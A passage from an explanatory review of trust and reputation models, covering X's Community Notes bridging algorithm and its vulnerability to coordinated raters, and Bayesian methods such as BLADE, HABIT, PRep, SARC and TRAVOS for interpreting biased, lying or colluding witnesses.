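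The single-weight rule needed more votes per item before it helped. The consensus was accurate enough to lower the adversaries' weights only with five or seven votes, and even then the rule improved little on a majority vote.

### Community Notes

The social network X uses a related method to decide which Community Notes to show. Users who join the programme write these notes to add context to possibly misleading posts, and other contributors rate each one as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. At first, a note needed 84% Helpful ratings. In February 2022 the company replaced this rule with one that requires a note to appeal to people who usually disagree, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) call "bridging-based" in *Birdwatch*.

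The algorithm converts the three ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0 and predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is the rater's leniency and iₙ is the note's helpfulness. The last term represents viewpoint. If fᵤ and fₙ have the same sign, the rater and the note are on the same side and the predicted rating rises. The algorithm estimates all these values, including the viewpoints, from the ratings alone by minimising the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large values.

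*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalties as 0.15 for the i terms and 0.03 for the f terms. Because the penalty on viewpoint (f) is smaller, the algorithm tends to attribute support from one side to viewpoint. The basic rule is to show a note if iₙ exceeds 0.4 and fₙ lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

The table works through three notes with ten ratings each. It assumes that μ is 0.17, that all raters have average leniency (iᵤ = 0) and a viewpoint of either +0.5 or −0.5, and that the penalties apply once per rating.

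| Ratings | Share Helpful | iₙ | Size of fₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Helpful, all from one side | 100% | 0.35 | 0.86 | No |
| Five Helpful from one side, five Not Helpful from the other | 50% | 0.29 | 0.89 | No |
| Five Helpful from each side | 100% | 0.72 | 0 | Yes |

The old rule would have shown the first note as well as the third.

A large group on one side can't publish a note merely by outvoting the other. X applies a similar idea when it rejects notes. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) describes a rule under which a note counts as Not Helpful if it has at least three raters on each side, its average rating is 0.4 or less on both sides, and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less.

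The main model also keeps a record of each rater. It makes a first estimate using notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten. It then scores the raters, drops those who score too low, and fits the model again. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a rater's score is

(s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of the rater's valid ratings and s is the number that matched the note's final status. The penalty h counts the notes that the rater called Helpful although the system found them extremely abusive. A rating is valid only if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note received a status, so nobody can earn a good score by agreeing with known results.

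A rater needs a score of at least 0.66. A rater with 21 matches in 30 valid ratings scores 0.70, so the ratings count. If the rater also endorsed one extremely abusive note, the score falls to 0.37 and the second round ignores all the rater's ratings. X also drops raters whose own notes did badly, for example those with fewer than five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one. Community Notes learns a credibility score but uses it to filter. Topic-specific models skip this step because they have less data and the filter would remove too many ratings.

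X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check how the system behaves. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced 99.7% of the statuses X had assigned. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) ran the official code on all the data up to May 2026 and still used iₙ to measure helpfulness.

Truong and colleagues ran the code on simulated ratings, for which they knew the true helpfulness of every note. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With a realistic pattern of ratings, in which most people rate few notes, it withheld at least 30% of the helpful notes and usually more than 40%, even though every rater was honest.

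They then added raters who gave low ratings to helpful notes. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system published no helpful notes. Attackers who targeted only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of that side's helpful notes, and the other side's notes were unaffected. In polarised populations, or where people preferred to rate notes from a particular side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

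The rater filter caught most attackers when they were few. When they made up more than about 12% of raters, they changed the statuses of so many notes that their ratings matched the results, so the filter no longer removed them. Truong and colleagues suggest looking specifically for raters who undervalue published notes, and watching for a sudden fall in how many notes from one side are published. They did not simulate attackers who promote bad notes, but the requirement for support from both sides should make that harder.

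Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* reported in 2025 that users were organising on Telegram to suppress published notes by pushing them back to "Needs More Ratings", where the public can't see them.

It is harder to establish whether bridging selects better notes than a majority vote does. Wojcik and colleagues found in surveys that people with different political affiliations considered the notes it chose more helpful than those chosen by the old rule. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, had ten independent evaluators judge 80 notes from before the change and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bertani and colleagues also found that raters' estimated viewpoints became less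 sharply divided into two camps, which they interpret as a possible response to the new incentives.

A similar shift can also occur because raters judge less independently. In September 2022 X introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's ratings match a note's final status. New contributors need a high enough score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. Existing users shifted more than new ones, so a change in who was rating probably doesn't explain all of it. Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that minority raters began to anticipate the majority's verdict. If so, agreement between ratings became weaker evidence that a note was good.

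One method weights raters by how predictable they are instead of how often they agree with the result. It first fits the Community Notes model, then weights each rater by one divided by the variance of the model's errors in predicting that rater's ratings. Iterative filtering uses the same weight, but here the model has already accounted for leniency and viewpoint, so a rater who regularly dissents can keep their influence. The method predicted unseen ratings better than X's algorithm did, but predicting ratings is different from identifying accurate notes. A liar who gives low ratings to every note from one side is also highly predictable, and could keep a large weight.

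## Is a biased or lying witness still useful?

A witness that lies in a predictable way can be as useful as an honest one if the truster knows the pattern. Filtering removes such a witness's reports, and credibility weighting reduces their weight towards zero, so both discard information the truster could have used.

Suppose a seller is equally likely to be good or bad, and a witness reports the opposite of the truth 90% of the time. It calls a good seller bad with probability 0.9 and a bad seller bad with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, a "bad" report raises the probability that the seller is good to

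(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A "good" report from an honest witness that is right 90% of the time would have the same effect. If the truster instead gives the liar a credibility near zero, its estimate stays at 0.5.

A report is informative only if the witness treats good and bad sellers differently.

| Witness | Good sellers it calls bad | Bad sellers it calls bad | Chance that the seller is good after a "bad" report |
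|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 10% | 90% | 0.10 |
| Inverts 90% of its reports | 90% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Criticises every seller | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

In Teacy's example, TRAVOS gave almost no weight to the competitor's negative report. The agent's dealings after the competitor's earlier criticisms give the supplier an estimated chance of success of 12/17, or 0.71. If the competitor praises bad suppliers, its criticism is evidence in the supplier's favour. If it criticises every supplier, 0.71 is just the market's overall success rate, and the agent loses nothing by ignoring the report.

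### Learning what a rating means

*Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change* (Regan, Poupart and Cohen, 2006) proposed BLADE, a model that translates ratings instead of discounting them. BLADE describes each seller by features, such as delivery time, and estimates how often each feature value occurs. For each witness, it also learns an *evaluation function*, a table of how likely the witness is to give each rating when the features take particular values. The table resembles Dawid and Skene's error tables, but the truster's own dealings determine what it means, so a majority of liars cannot reverse the labels.

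In an example from Regan and colleagues, a buyer has had ten dealings with one seller, nine on time and one late. A witness reports being unsatisfied with this seller nine times and satisfied once. The buyer learns that "unsatisfied" from this witness tends to mean "on time". When the witness then reports being satisfied nine times and unsatisfied once with a seller the buyer doesn't know, the buyer infers that this seller is usually late. The buyer doesn't need to know whether the witness is lying or cares about something that happens to go with late delivery.

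One known seller gives the buyer little evidence for that inference. The buyer has seen how the witness rates a punctual seller, but very little of how it rates a late one. If both start from uniform assumptions and the buyer follows BLADE's updating rules, a single "satisfied" rating of the new seller raises the probability of a late delivery only from 0.5 to about 0.7. The buyer would learn much more from a second known seller that was usually late.

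Regan and colleagues tested BLADE against TRAVOS and the Beta Reputation System with its filter. The buyer dealt directly with 11 sellers whose success rates ranged from 0 to 1, then used 20 witnesses to judge 11 other sellers. Deceptive witnesses always reported the opposite of what they had seen. As the share of deceptive witnesses rose from none to all, the errors of the two older models grew, while BLADE's did not change. When the witnesses were erratic instead of deceptive, all three models did about equally badly, because random ratings carry no information about the sellers. Ratings that are always reversed are the easiest lies for BLADE to translate, so the first result shows the best that translation can achieve.

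Haghpanah and desJardins (2012) object in *PRep* that BLADE works well only with extremely honest or extremely dishonest witnesses, and that it discounts a witness who is honest 70% of the time. But a witness who is right 70% of the time provides less information than one at either extreme, and under Bayes' rule its report moves an estimate of 0.5 only to 0.7. Five such witnesses who agree, and whose errors are independent, move it to 0.99.

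### HABIT

*An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation*, by Teacy, Luck and colleagues, presents HABIT, a different method with two levels. The lower level holds a separate model for each pair of observer and trustee, such as one beta curve for the truster's experience with a seller and another for a witness's reports about that seller. The upper level describes how these curves are related across trustees. In effect, each seller is a row in a table, with one column for the truster's experience and one for each witness's reports, and HABIT searches for relations between the columns.

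BLADE is designed to relate single ratings to single outcomes, although the truster and the witness never observe the same dealing. If a seller succeeds half the time, BLADE can't distinguish an accurate witness from one that answers at random. HABIT compares whole records, so a witness gains credibility by correctly describing a seller as erratic.

Teacy and colleagues built two versions of the upper level. One uses a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which captures straight-line relations such as "this witness always gives one star less than I would". The other uses a *Dirichlet process*, which estimates a new seller's rating as a weighted average of the truster's estimates for known sellers and a starting assumption of 0.5. Known sellers get more weight when the reports about them closely match those about the new seller.

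Suppose the truster has had eight good dealings with seller A and eight bad ones with seller B, and a witness has reported the reverse of both records. The witness now reports eight failures with seller C, which the truster has never tried. A's reports match, so A gets a weight of 9/17, or 0.53. B gets practically none, and the starting assumption gets 1/9, or 0.11, if the model's one adjustable constant is 1. The estimate for C is

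(0.53 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.5) / (0.53 + 0.11) = 0.83

The seller looks good because the witness reported eight failures. If the witness had reported eight failures for each of A, B and C, A and B would have equal weights and the estimate would be 0.5, which is right for a witness that criticises everyone.

The same formula works when nobody has reported on the new seller. All known sellers then count equally, so a truster that has had eight failures with each of 20 sellers estimates the next one at 0.12 instead of 0.5. If ten of the 20 had always succeeded and ten had always failed, the estimate would stay at 0.5. As reports and dealings accumulate, they outweigh this group average.

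Teacy and colleagues suggest putting newcomers in a separate group to deal with whitewashing, in which an agent with a bad record returns under a new name. If many newcomers turn out to be old offenders, the truster learns to expect less of newcomers. Honest newcomers are then trusted less too, but only in proportion to how common the offenders are. Giving every newcomer the lowest possible rating would instead penalise them all from the start.

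### How HABIT performed

Teacy and colleagues ran simulations to compare HABIT with BLADE and with a truster that ignored all evidence. In each simulation, the truster had to judge one seller it had never tried, after gathering its own experience and one witness's reports on up to 250 other sellers.

- **No reports, similar sellers:** HABIT predicted better than the truster that ignored the evidence, while BLADE, which doesn't use group behaviour, did no better. When the sellers had little in common, HABIT did no worse.
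- **An accurate witness:** HABIT always did at least as well as BLADE, and its lead grew with more evidence. Across the experiments, its average error was as little as half of BLADE's.
- **Half of the reported outcomes random:** BLADE gained nothing from the witness. HABIT still improved, but needed more evidence than with an accurate witness.
- **All reported outcomes random:** One Gaussian version did worse than ignoring the witness. It had only seven reported dealings for each known seller, too few to expose the witness, but 148 for the new one, and it took the long record at face value. A version that began by assuming reports were worthless avoided the mistake.

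The experiments show that HABIT handles noise better than BLADE, but not how well it interprets lies, because none of these witnesses inverted its reports.

Another test of HABIT used real response times from 50 news websites, which four computers polled every minute for three to four days. A computer in Southampton acted as the truster, and the witnesses were two others on the same network and one on a rural connection in Ireland. The Gaussian version predicted a new site's speed better from the Irish reports than from the other sites' behaviour alone. It did better still with the local reports, with an error close to zero. All the witnesses were honest, and the Irish reports were useful even though they came from a different connection. But the task was easy because response times at each site varied little, and this version needed at least five known sites before it could use any evidence.

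Parhizkar and colleagues suspect that HABIT did poorly in *Indirect Trust is Simple to Establish* because its strength is handling direct experience. The set-up also seems to have put HABIT at a disadvantage. The truster began with no dealings, and because HABIT doesn't assume that a report of "good" means the seller is good, even honest reports were no use until the truster had tried several sellers. Parhizkar and colleagues also chose the Dirichlet-process version, which Teacy and colleagues warn has trouble when there are only a few sellers, each with a long record, as in this test. With about 300 dealings in each record, if the new seller's reported rate is 0.9, a known seller with the same reported rate counts about 16 times as much as the starting assumption, but one with a reported rate of 0.8 counts only 0.04 times as much, so the truster learns almost nothing from it.

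In the one attack that HABIT handled well, liars reported constant failure for good sellers and told the truth about bad ones. A liar's report of constant failure was therefore a sign of a good seller, which may be why HABIT, which learns what reports mean, did so well.

### PRep

In PRep, the model of Haghpanah and desJardins, a witness is realistic, optimistic or pessimistic. An optimistic witness reports each bad outcome as good with some fixed probability, and a pessimistic witness does the reverse. The truster considers one realistic type, seven optimistic types and seven pessimistic types, with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.7 in each direction. It compares the witness's report on a trustee with its own experience of that trustee and uses Bayes' rule to find the most likely type.

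It can then correct later reports. If an optimistic witness changes bad outcomes with probability ω and reports g good dealings out of n, the true number of good dealings is about

(g − ωn) / (1 − ω)

With ω at 0.3, a report of 13 good dealings out of 20 becomes (13 − 6)/0.7, or 10. PRep can learn quickly because it needs only one number per witness, but it has no type for a witness that changes outcomes in both directions, such as the inverter.

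The agents in Haghpanah and desJardins' experiments play a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. The first comparison was between PRep and HAPTIC, which learns a partner's competence and integrity from direct experience alone. Over 100 runs with mostly biased witnesses, PRep earned an average of 2.17 points a round and HAPTIC 1.89. With perfectly honest witnesses, PRep would have earned 2.18, so the bias lowered its score by only 0.01 points a round.

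HAPTIC uses no reports, so this result doesn't separate the value of translating reports from the value of having them. Another experiment does, using a witness that changed 40% of bad outcomes into good ones. A version of PRep that used the reports without translating them earned about as much as HAPTIC, and the full version earned more than either.

Haghpanah and desJardins compared PRep with TRAVOS when the truster had ten rounds with a partner and reports from ten witnesses, about 41% of them realistic. PRep's average error in estimating the partner's competence was 0.043, compared with 0.078 for TRAVOS, and it earned 2.26 points a round to TRAVOS's 2.09. PRep did better even though they gave TRAVOS the partner's true integrity, which PRep had to estimate. The advantage disappeared when the truster had 30 direct rounds, because by then the truster hardly needed the witnesses.

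PRep can also misclassify witnesses when the truster's experience is one-sided. If a partner always cooperates, an optimistic witness gives the same report as a realistic one, so it looks realistic. In one experiment with 100 witnesses, PRep classed about 28 as realistic when only about seven were.

### Witnesses with other standards

Many witnesses disagree with the truster without lying. In *A Subjectivity Alignment Approach for Effective Reputation Computation*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two reasons. Buyers may judge the same fact differently; for example, one may find a $1,500 computer expensive while another doesn't. They may also care about different things, such as price or quality. If a strict buyer gives three stars where the truster would give five, a filter may remove the buyer as an outlier, or the buyer's credibility score may fall. But if the buyer is consistently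 this strict, the truster can still use the ratings by treating three stars as five.

Fang and colleagues' method, SARC, learns these differences from detailed descriptions of purchases. Each buyer rates a few purchases and records facts about them, such as price and processor speed. The buyer's software learns which facts tend to go with each rating and shares the result. Another buyer's software can then infer the likely facts from a rating and predict the rating its own user would give. Unlike BLADE, SARC doesn't require the two buyers to have dealt with the same seller.

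In a simulated computer market with 50 sellers and 200 buyers, SARC estimated sellers' reputations more accurately than BLADE or TRAVOS, both of which did only slightly better than a plain average. About six detailed reviews per buyer were enough. BLADE was much less accurate than SARC when buyers had up to 30% of their dealings with the same sellers. When more than half of the buyers lied, BLADE was also less accurate than TRAVOS. This contrasts with Regan and colleagues' own result and suggests that BLADE's immunity to liars depends on plenty of shared experience. SARC had the advantage of detailed reviews, which the other models didn't use, and it requires buyers to describe their purchases truthfully while it learns their standards.

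### What translation costs

A credibility score is one number per witness, but a translation table can be large. If delivery time has five possible values and ratings run from 1 to 10, BLADE must learn 45 independent probabilities for each witness. Three such features have 125 combinations, which require 1,125 probabilities. The Gaussian version of HABIT needs 252 means and covariances for a truster with 20 witnesses, even if every outcome is simply good or bad. The truster can estimate these numbers only from sellers that both it and the witnesses know, and such sellers are scarce in markets like eBay. Teacy and colleagues accept that a simpler model may learn faster when witnesses are honest and share the truster's standards.

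Translation is also riskier if the witness changes. Suppose the truster has learned that a witness inverts 90% of its reports, and the witness then starts telling the truth 90% of the time. After a "bad" report, the truster puts the chance of a good seller at 0.9, but the correct figure is 0.1. If it had ignored the witness, its estimate would have stayed at 0.5. A truster that sees a one-in-four chance that the witness has switched should lower its estimate to 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.70. If it thinks a switch is as likely as not, the report should leave its estimate at 0.5.

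Regan and colleagues found that adding a forgetting factor to BLADE greatly sped up recovery after a seller changed, but made estimates less stable before the change. They expected the same for witnesses who change but did not test it. In Fang and colleagues' market, BLADE lost almost all its advantage over a plain average when buyers changed their standards, because the truster needed new shared dealings to relearn those standards.

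A witness can also treat sellers differently. Haghpanah and desJardins assume it doesn't, and HABIT applies the same relation to every trustee in a group. If a witness is honest about every seller except a business partner, the truster will take its praise of the partner literally. Regan and colleagues acknowledge this danger and rely on other witnesses to dilute the false praise.

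## Is it a mistake to reject a rating because it disagrees with the rest?

Muller and colleagues argue that rejecting a report because it disagrees with other evidence is a form of confirmation bias. One of their examples is a buyer who ignores other people's warnings about a seller because the seller has not cheated this buyer. The buyer's mistake is to leave the warnings out of the calculation. The buyer could reasonably consider them and still decide that their own good experience counts for more. Ignoring the warnings makes the buyer overconfident, and that overconfidence becomes a reason to reject the next one.

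### Why independent reports need no comparison

The argument rests on a theorem about witnesses who act independently. Let B be the seller's success rate, r₁ to rₙ the reports about the seller, and e any evidence about other sellers. Then

p(B | r₁, …, rₙ, e) ∝ p(B | r₁, e) × … × p(B | rₙ, e) / p(B)^(n − 1)

where ∝ means that the truster rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the truster works out what it would believe from each report alone, multiplies these beliefs together, and divides by its starting belief often enough that the starting belief counts only once.

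Suppose the truster starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a seller is good, and two witnesses, each right 70% of the time, praise the seller. Either report alone would raise the odds to 9.3 to 1. Multiplying the two results counts the starting odds twice, so the product, 87 to 1, has to be divided by 4. This gives the correct odds of about 22 to 1, or a probability of 0.96.

The proof uses the fact that an independent witness's report depends only on how the seller behaves and how that witness reports. Once these are fixed, the probability of all the reports together is the product of their separate probabilities. The truster can calculate each probability from one report alone and then multiply them, so it reaches the exact answer without comparing reports or rejecting any for disagreeing with the rest. It can also store its current belief and update it as reports arrive, without going back to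 the old ones.

People who filter are right that a surprising report is more likely to be false. Muller and colleagues accept this, but show that Bayes' rule already allows for it. Let q be the probability that a report is true, judged on its own. If a false report says nothing about the seller, the belief from this report alone is

q × p_true(B) + (1 − q) × p_flat(B)

where p_true is the curve for a true report and p_flat is the uniform curve. The truster multiplies this by its existing belief. If the report conflicts strongly with that belief, the two curves barely overlap, so the first term almost vanishes. The second term leaves the existing belief as it was.

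For example, suppose a truster has had eight good dealings with a seller, and a witness with q = 0.5 reports eight bad ones. The probability that the report is true drops to about 0.0004, and the truster's estimate stays at 0.90. Filtering out the report would give practically the same result. Weighting and filtering differ more when the conflict is milder or the witness is more credible. If the truster has had only three good dealings and a witness with q = 0.9 makes the same report, the probability that it is true drops to 0.14, and the estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.73. With filtering, the estimate would stay at 0.80.

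Giving little weight to contrary evidence is therefore not a bias in itself. *Mathematical models of confirmation bias* (2022) also calls this discounting "not irrational", although it can make a wrong belief persist for a long time.

### What rejection costs

Muller and colleagues measured the loss from filtering in a simple simulated market. A seller's integrity is a number between 0 and 1 that falls into one of ten equal bins. Each witness names the right bin with probability 0.5 and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Each report therefore multiplies the odds of the bin it names over any other bin by nine. A truster that filters rejects any report naming a bin to which it currently assigns a probability of 5% or less.

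In one run, three witnesses reported 0.04, 0.07 and 0.72. After the first two reports, the truster put 90% of its belief on the lowest bin and 1.1% on each of the others, so the filter rejected the third report. Without the filter, the truster would have put 83% on the lowest bin and 9% on the bin from 0.7 to 0.8. The result also depends on the order of the reports, since all three would have passed if 0.72 had come first. When the truster instead began with one good interaction of its own and a report of 0.43, it rejected 0.04 and 0.07 and accepted 0.72.

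The first two witnesses name the same wrong bin with probability 1/36. After that, a truster that doesn't filter needs only three correct reports to put the right bin back in the lead, but one that filters rejects every correct report, however many arrive. Muller and colleagues found that the filtering truster's average error, measured as one divided by the probability density at the true value, then grows exponentially with the number of reports. Each further report has a 1 in 18 chance of naming the same wrong bin and making the error eight or nine times larger, so the average rises by about 40% per report. In 56% of runs, however, none of the next ten reports would name that bin.

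The risk of a false start under their rule is higher than 1/36. If the first two reports name two different wrong bins, each remaining bin holds 1/26 of the belief, or 3.8%, which is again below the cutoff. A truster with no dealings of its own therefore rejects reports that name the correct bin whenever the first two reports are both wrong, which happens with probability 1/4.

Muller and colleagues also ran a game 10,000 times in which three trusters received the same offers, with random gains and losses. One used all the reports, one filtered them, and one ignored them. The filter rejected reports that named the correct bin in 15% to 20% of cases. With ten reports, the first two trusters still decided differently on at most about 10% of offers. The filtering truster earned less than the one that used every report, but clearly more than the one that ignored them. Its losses stayed modest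 because a truster can lose only a limited amount on one bad decision, however wrong its belief is.

The truster that used all the reports knew that exactly half of the witnesses were reliable and how the others chose their answers. With this information, Bayes' rule gives the best possible decisions on average, so no filter could have done better. The game measures how much worse a truster's decisions become when it filters reports instead of doing the exact calculation, which few real trusters can do.

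### When agreement between witnesses matters

The theorem doesn't cover witnesses who collude. Suppose a seller is equally likely to be good or bad and has five ratings. There is a 20% chance that the seller controls all five accounts and makes them praise it. Otherwise the five witnesses are independent and each is right 70% of the time.

| Ratings | Chance the seller is good if the witnesses are surely independent | Chance the seller is good if they may be colluding |
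|---|---|---|
| Five good | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Four good, one bad | 0.93 | 0.93 |

When collusion is possible, one bad rating among five makes the seller look better, because it shows that the seller doesn't control all five accounts. The truster can discover this only by comparing the ratings. A filter that rejected the bad rating for disagreeing with the other four would discard the most reassuring one.

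Muller and colleagues also argue against filtering when witnesses collude, but concede that their argument "does not constitute a proof". Members of a coalition can all say the same thing, so a rule that favours common opinions works less well as the coalition grows. A seller could also treat a group of honest buyers badly so that their similar complaints look coordinated. Muller and colleagues recommend clustering algorithms for finding coalitions. This somewhat weakens the case for a general ban on comparing ratings, since such algorithms can work by comparing them.

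The narrower criticism of rules that reject reports for contradicting the truster's own experience, such as the deviation test, applies even when witnesses collude. The truster can still calculate what its own dealings imply separately from what the reports imply, then multiply the two.

The theorem also has a gap when the truster learns about the witnesses from sellers it has never tried. The last step of the proof treats the witnesses' reliabilities as independent given the evidence e, but shared evidence can link them. Suppose each seller is equally likely to be good or bad, and two witnesses are each honest with probability 2/3 and otherwise always report the opposite of the truth. Both have praised seller Y, which the truster has never tried, and both now praise seller X.

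Since the witnesses agree about Y, either both are honest or both invert. The prior probabilities of these cases are 4/9 and 1/9, so given the agreement, the probability that both are honest is 4/5. X is good if they are honest and bad if they invert, so the correct probability that X is good is also 4/5. The theorem's formula gives 16/17 because it counts the agreement about Y twice. Each witness's praise of X, taken with the evidence about Y, gives odds of 4 to 1 that X is good, and the formula multiplies the two to get 16 to 1. Without the evidence about Y, the formula gives the correct answer of 4/5. The problem also disappears if the truster knows from its own experience how Y behaves, because it can then check each witness separately.

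A similar problem arises when the truster doesn't know how honest witnesses are in general. Suppose it thinks the share of correct reports in this market is equally likely to be 90% or 55%, and 14 of 20 witnesses call a seller good while six call it bad. If the truster treats each witness as independently 72.5% reliable, the average of the two rates, it gets a probability of 0.9996 that the seller is good. But six dissenters would be very unusual if 90% of reports were correct, so the rate is probably 55%. Taking that into account lowers the probability to 0.85. Here too, the truster should change how much weight it gives to all the reports, and has no reason to delete the six.

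### Filtering as a cheap substitute

The exact calculation requires the truster to know how often witnesses lie and what they say when they do. The Beta Reputation System has no model of how witnesses lie and counts every report as true, so it doesn't give a false report less influence for being surprising. The quantile filter partly corrects for this.

The table uses the earlier example of a seller that always delivers and 20 witnesses, some of whom swap their good and bad counts. The last column is for a truster that applies Bayes' rule and assumes each witness is honest with probability 0.7, regardless of how many actually lie.

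| Liars among the 20 | Adding all counts | Quantile filter | Bayes' rule, assuming 70% honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Bayes' rule does at least as well as the filter in every row. It also handles a liar that claims 800 failures better, because the claim still counts as only one witness's report. When most witnesses lie, however, the Bayesian truster fails as badly as the filter, because its assumption about the witnesses is wrong.

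A more cautious assumption causes a different problem. If the truster assumes that only 51% of witnesses are honest, its estimate with six liars is 0.58, while the filter reaches 0.99 without assuming a specific percentage. The best argument for filtering is that a truster that knows only that most witnesses are probably honest can get a usable answer from a simple rule, without having to describe how the others lie.

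Muller and colleagues accept part of this defence. They call the filter an improvement on no filtering, and they don't oppose every rule of this kind. But they want anyone who proposes one to show that it is the better alternative, not just that it beats an unprotected system.

In *How to Use Information Theory to Mitigate Unfair Rating Attacks*, some of the same researchers (Muller, Wang and colleagues) later reached a more general result about discarding reports. They measure how much a set of ratings reduces the truster's uncertainty about the best choice, and prove that removing suspicious witnesses can never increase this reduction, even if the witnesses collude. This is because extra evidence cannot increase uncertainty on average for a truster that interprets it correctly.

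They also identify when removing a witness loses no information. Suppose there are two equally likely options and honest witnesses always name the right one. If a witness is honest with probability 0.3, an attacker can make its reports worthless by telling the truth two times in seven, since the reports are then right half the time. Removing this witness therefore loses nothing in the worst case. If the witness is honest with probability 0.7, its reports provide at least 0.12 bits of the one bit the truster needs, even if the attacker always lies, and removing the witness would discard that information.

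If collecting ratings takes a lot of resources, Muller and colleagues recommend asking the witnesses most likely to be honest first. Between two that seem equally honest, they prefer the one with the shorter history, because its next report will reveal more about it. They also show that the truster can safely ignore a witness that has never dealt with the seller.

These results assume that the truster makes the best possible use of the ratings. A truster that only adds up the counts can still do better by removing a witness, because it misinterprets that witness's reports.

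### Does TRAVOS make the same mistake?

Teacy and colleagues call TRAVOS exogenous. Muller and colleagues count it among the models that commit the fallacy, and say that the rejection rule in their simulation resembles TRAVOS's method.

The simulation's rule and TRAVOS both calculate what share of a curve lies in the bin a report falls in, but they use different curves. The rule uses the truster's current belief about the seller, while TRAVOS uses the outcomes that followed similar reports from the same witness. Suppose a truster has had eight good dealings with a seller and a witness reports eight failures, which falls in the bin below 0.2. Less than a millionth of the truster's belief lies in that bin, so the simulation's rule would reject the report. But if ten failures followed this witness's earlier reports in the same bin, TRAVOS gives the new report an accuracy of 0.91 and lowers the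 truster's estimate of the seller from 0.90 to 0.54.

The criticism is still partly right. TRAVOS scores a witness on outcomes with any seller, including the one the truster is now judging. If the truster keeps dealing with that seller after hearing the report, each outcome counts once as direct evidence about the seller and again as evidence about the witness, whose report then loses weight. This double counting is small if the witness's record comes mostly from other sellers, and the truster could avoid it by leaving out outcomes with the current seller.

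In *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, the economists Hsiaw and Cheng (2016) call this kind of double counting "pre-screening". People use an expert's statements to judge the expert's credibility, then use that judgement to interpret the same statements. Suppose a truster thinks a seller is good with probability 0.8, and a witness says the seller is bad. The witness is equally likely to be always right or to answer by tossing a coin. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the seller is good falls to 0.57, and the probability that the witness is always right falls from 0.5 to 0.29. A pre-screener redoes the calculation from 0.8 with 0.29 in place of 0.5 and ends at 0.69, while a truster that rejects the report stays at 0.80.

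Pre-screening also gives too much weight to reports that agree with what a person already believes. If the witness had praised the seller, the correct probability would be 0.92, but the pre-screener would reach 0.94. Hsiaw and Cheng show that people who make this mistake can end up disagreeing even when they start with the same beliefs and see the same information, because they met the experts in a different order. A dishonest source could also exploit how people judge credibility. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) describes sources that keep their audience by attacking the credibility of anyone who contradicts them.

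### Methods that still penalise conflict

The fallacy paper did not end the practice of trusting sources less when they disagree, even among its own authors. *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller, 2015), published the same year, proposes a method that does this. As in Yu and Singh's model, opinions consist of belief, disbelief and "don't know". The method multiplies the distance between two sources' estimates by how certain both are. It uses the result to reduce trust in both sources, and reduces it more for the less certain one.

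For example, suppose that after the truster has allowed for its initial trust in each source, one opinion is 0.8 belief and 0.2 "don't know", and the other is 0.8 disbelief and 0.2 "don't know". If the truster splits "don't know" evenly, the estimates are 0.9 and 0.1, a distance of 0.8. Both sources are 80% certain, so the degree of conflict is the distance times the two certainties, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51. Because the sources are equally certain, the truster splits the reduction evenly and cuts its trust in each by about 26%. It then combines the two opinions again using the lower trust values.

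Jøsang and colleagues tested whether the method reduced trust in the right sources. For randomly chosen pairs, the correlation between a source's error and the reduction in its trust was 0.33. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the source was right 10% of the time and the other source 90%. When the method revised trust in a good source paired with a bad one, the correlation was −0.05, so the revision was slightly counterproductive. They did not report whether the combined estimates became more accurate, or compare the method with a Bayesian calculation, which is the kind of evidence called for in the fallacy paper.

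Jie Zhang, who also co-wrote the fallacy paper, later worked on the same technique in *Multi-source trust revision* (Jøsang, Zhang and Wang, 2017). The more recent *Conflict Handling in Time-Dependent Subjective Networks* explicitly uses the tendency of the majority to resolve conflicts between several sources.

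## Which approach was more accurate in direct comparisons?

In simulations, TRAVOS usually estimated trustees more accurately than the quantile filter once the truster had some experience with the witnesses, especially when at least half of them lied. The filter was more accurate when the truster was new and most witnesses were honest. The evidence for both findings is weaker than one would expect from the number of papers, because people who had designed a competing model ran most of the experiments, and all the lies were simulated.

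### TRAVOS against the quantile filter

Teacy and colleagues compared the two models in 2006. The truster had to estimate the success rates of 101 providers, whose true rates ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. It had never dealt with any of them, so it relied entirely on 20 witnesses. Accurate witnesses reported their true counts. Noisy witnesses added a random error to their estimate, and lying witnesses reported one minus their estimate, so 0.9 became 0.1.

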